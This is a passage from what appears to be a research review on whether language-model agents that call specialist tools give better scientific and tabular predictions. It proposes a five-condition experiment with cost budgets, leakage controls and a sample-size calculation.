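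Here the orchestrator planned the project, which none of the three specialist programs can do. But the laboratory tests compared the new nanobodies with existing ones, so they measure the whole procedure rather than the agents' contribution. To show that the agents produced better designs, researchers would have to compare their procedure with one that human experts built from the same three programs. The agents may have done only as well as human experts would, which would save time without improving the designs.

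In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing the same language models with and without a large set of chemistry tools. The tools did not consistently help. They were most useful for specialised tasks, such as predicting how to synthesise a molecule. On exam-style questions, where correct reasoning mattered more, the models sometimes did worse with tools. Similarly, a system that calls a tool for every EywaBench question may do badly enough on the 78 language questions to cancel its gains on the rest.

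More recent work on molecules also supports using tools for specialised tasks, at least with small models. Rezaee cites a 2026 study by Bougiatiotis and colleagues of small language models that read molecules as SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The models had trouble with rings and branches until they received information from graph-based tools, which suggests that the gain came from the tools. However, text need not be the obstacle, since MoLFormer, a specialist model trained on 1.1 billion SMILES strings, outperformed graph neural networks on several tasks.

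### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would test one current language model on the same prediction tasks under four conditions and add a fifth condition without a language model.

| Condition | Language model | Can run code | Can call a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | yes | no | no |
| Code | yes | yes | no |
| Specialist | yes | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |
| Script | no | fixed program | always |

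The script would choose the specialist by data type, as suggested for EywaBench, using settings written in advance. In the code condition, the language model would have standard packages such as LightGBM but no internet access, because it could otherwise install TabPFN, which would turn the condition into "both".

If L is the average error in a condition, three differences answer separate questions:

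- L(text) − L(specialist) is the benefit of a specialist to a language model that cannot run code.
- L(code) − L(both) is the benefit of a specialist to one that can.
- L(script) − L(both) is the benefit of having a language model in charge.

EywaBench measured only the first difference. Suppose, as an illustration, that the errors were 0.30 for text, 0.22 for code, 0.20 for the specialist, 0.19 for both and 0.20 for the script. The first difference, between text and the specialist, would be 0.10, which looks like strong support for delegation. The second, between code and both, would be only 0.03, because code had already achieved most of the improvement. The third, between the script and both, would be 0.01, so a company with one recurring question could use the script and lose almost no accuracy. A company whose employees ask a different question every day would still want the language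 model, since nobody could write a script for each one.

The conditions must cost the same, because debate in the Eywa experiments recovered much of the specialist's advantage simply by using more tokens. Researchers could set several budgets, such as 1 cent, 10 cents and a dollar per task, and count the specialist's computing time along with the language model's tokens. The language model could spend its budget on longer reasoning or a vote over repeated answers in the text condition, and on trying more models in the code condition. The results would show which approach is best at each budget, and this might change as the budget grows.

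The test data must be new to every model, including the specialists. Rezaee cites evidence of leakage in benchmarks for time-series foundation models, so a test on public series could overstate the accuracy of Chronos as easily as that of a language model. Researchers could record every forecast before the outcome occurs and use private company records for tasks on tables. Some tasks should include useful text, where a language model has the most to add, and others should contain only numbers.

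Two hundred tasks would be too few. Suppose the difference in score between two conditions varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

n = (2.8 × 0.2 / d)²

tasks. For a difference of 0.04, that is 196, about the size of EywaBench. For 0.02 it is 784, and researchers would need that many for each type of data they wanted to judge separately. With only 40 tables, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 or more.

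The test on artificial tasks that Rezaee proposes has five different conditions:

1. a specialist architecture designed for the structure in the data
2. a language model that reads the data as plain text
3. the same, with the relevant rule stated in words, for example that row order does not matter
4. the same plain text with worked examples instead of the rule
5. a standardised text format that loses no information

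Each run would use a newly generated rule, and the main measure would be whether the output follows that rule, rather than accuracy. Rezaee leaves out code, tools and data encoders because the aim is to test whether the language model can do the computation itself. A model could fail that test badly and still give the phone company excellent predictions by writing twenty lines of Python. It could also pass on small artificial tasks but be too expensive to use on a real table.

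Running each task with both meaningful and random column names, as in Rezaee's design, would improve the experiment on real tasks. The drop in accuracy with random names would show how much each condition depends on general knowledge.

Rezaee proposes a separate project to measure how much an orchestrator contributes, using the method Tan and colleagues applied to forecasting systems, which is to remove the language model and measure what is lost. Something still has to call the specialist, so the natural replacement for the orchestrator is the fixed script. A stricter version would also replay the language model's choices of tool and settings but leave out its final edits to the answer. Comparing these two versions with the full system would separate the value of choosing tools and settings well from the value of changing the specialist's prediction afterwards.
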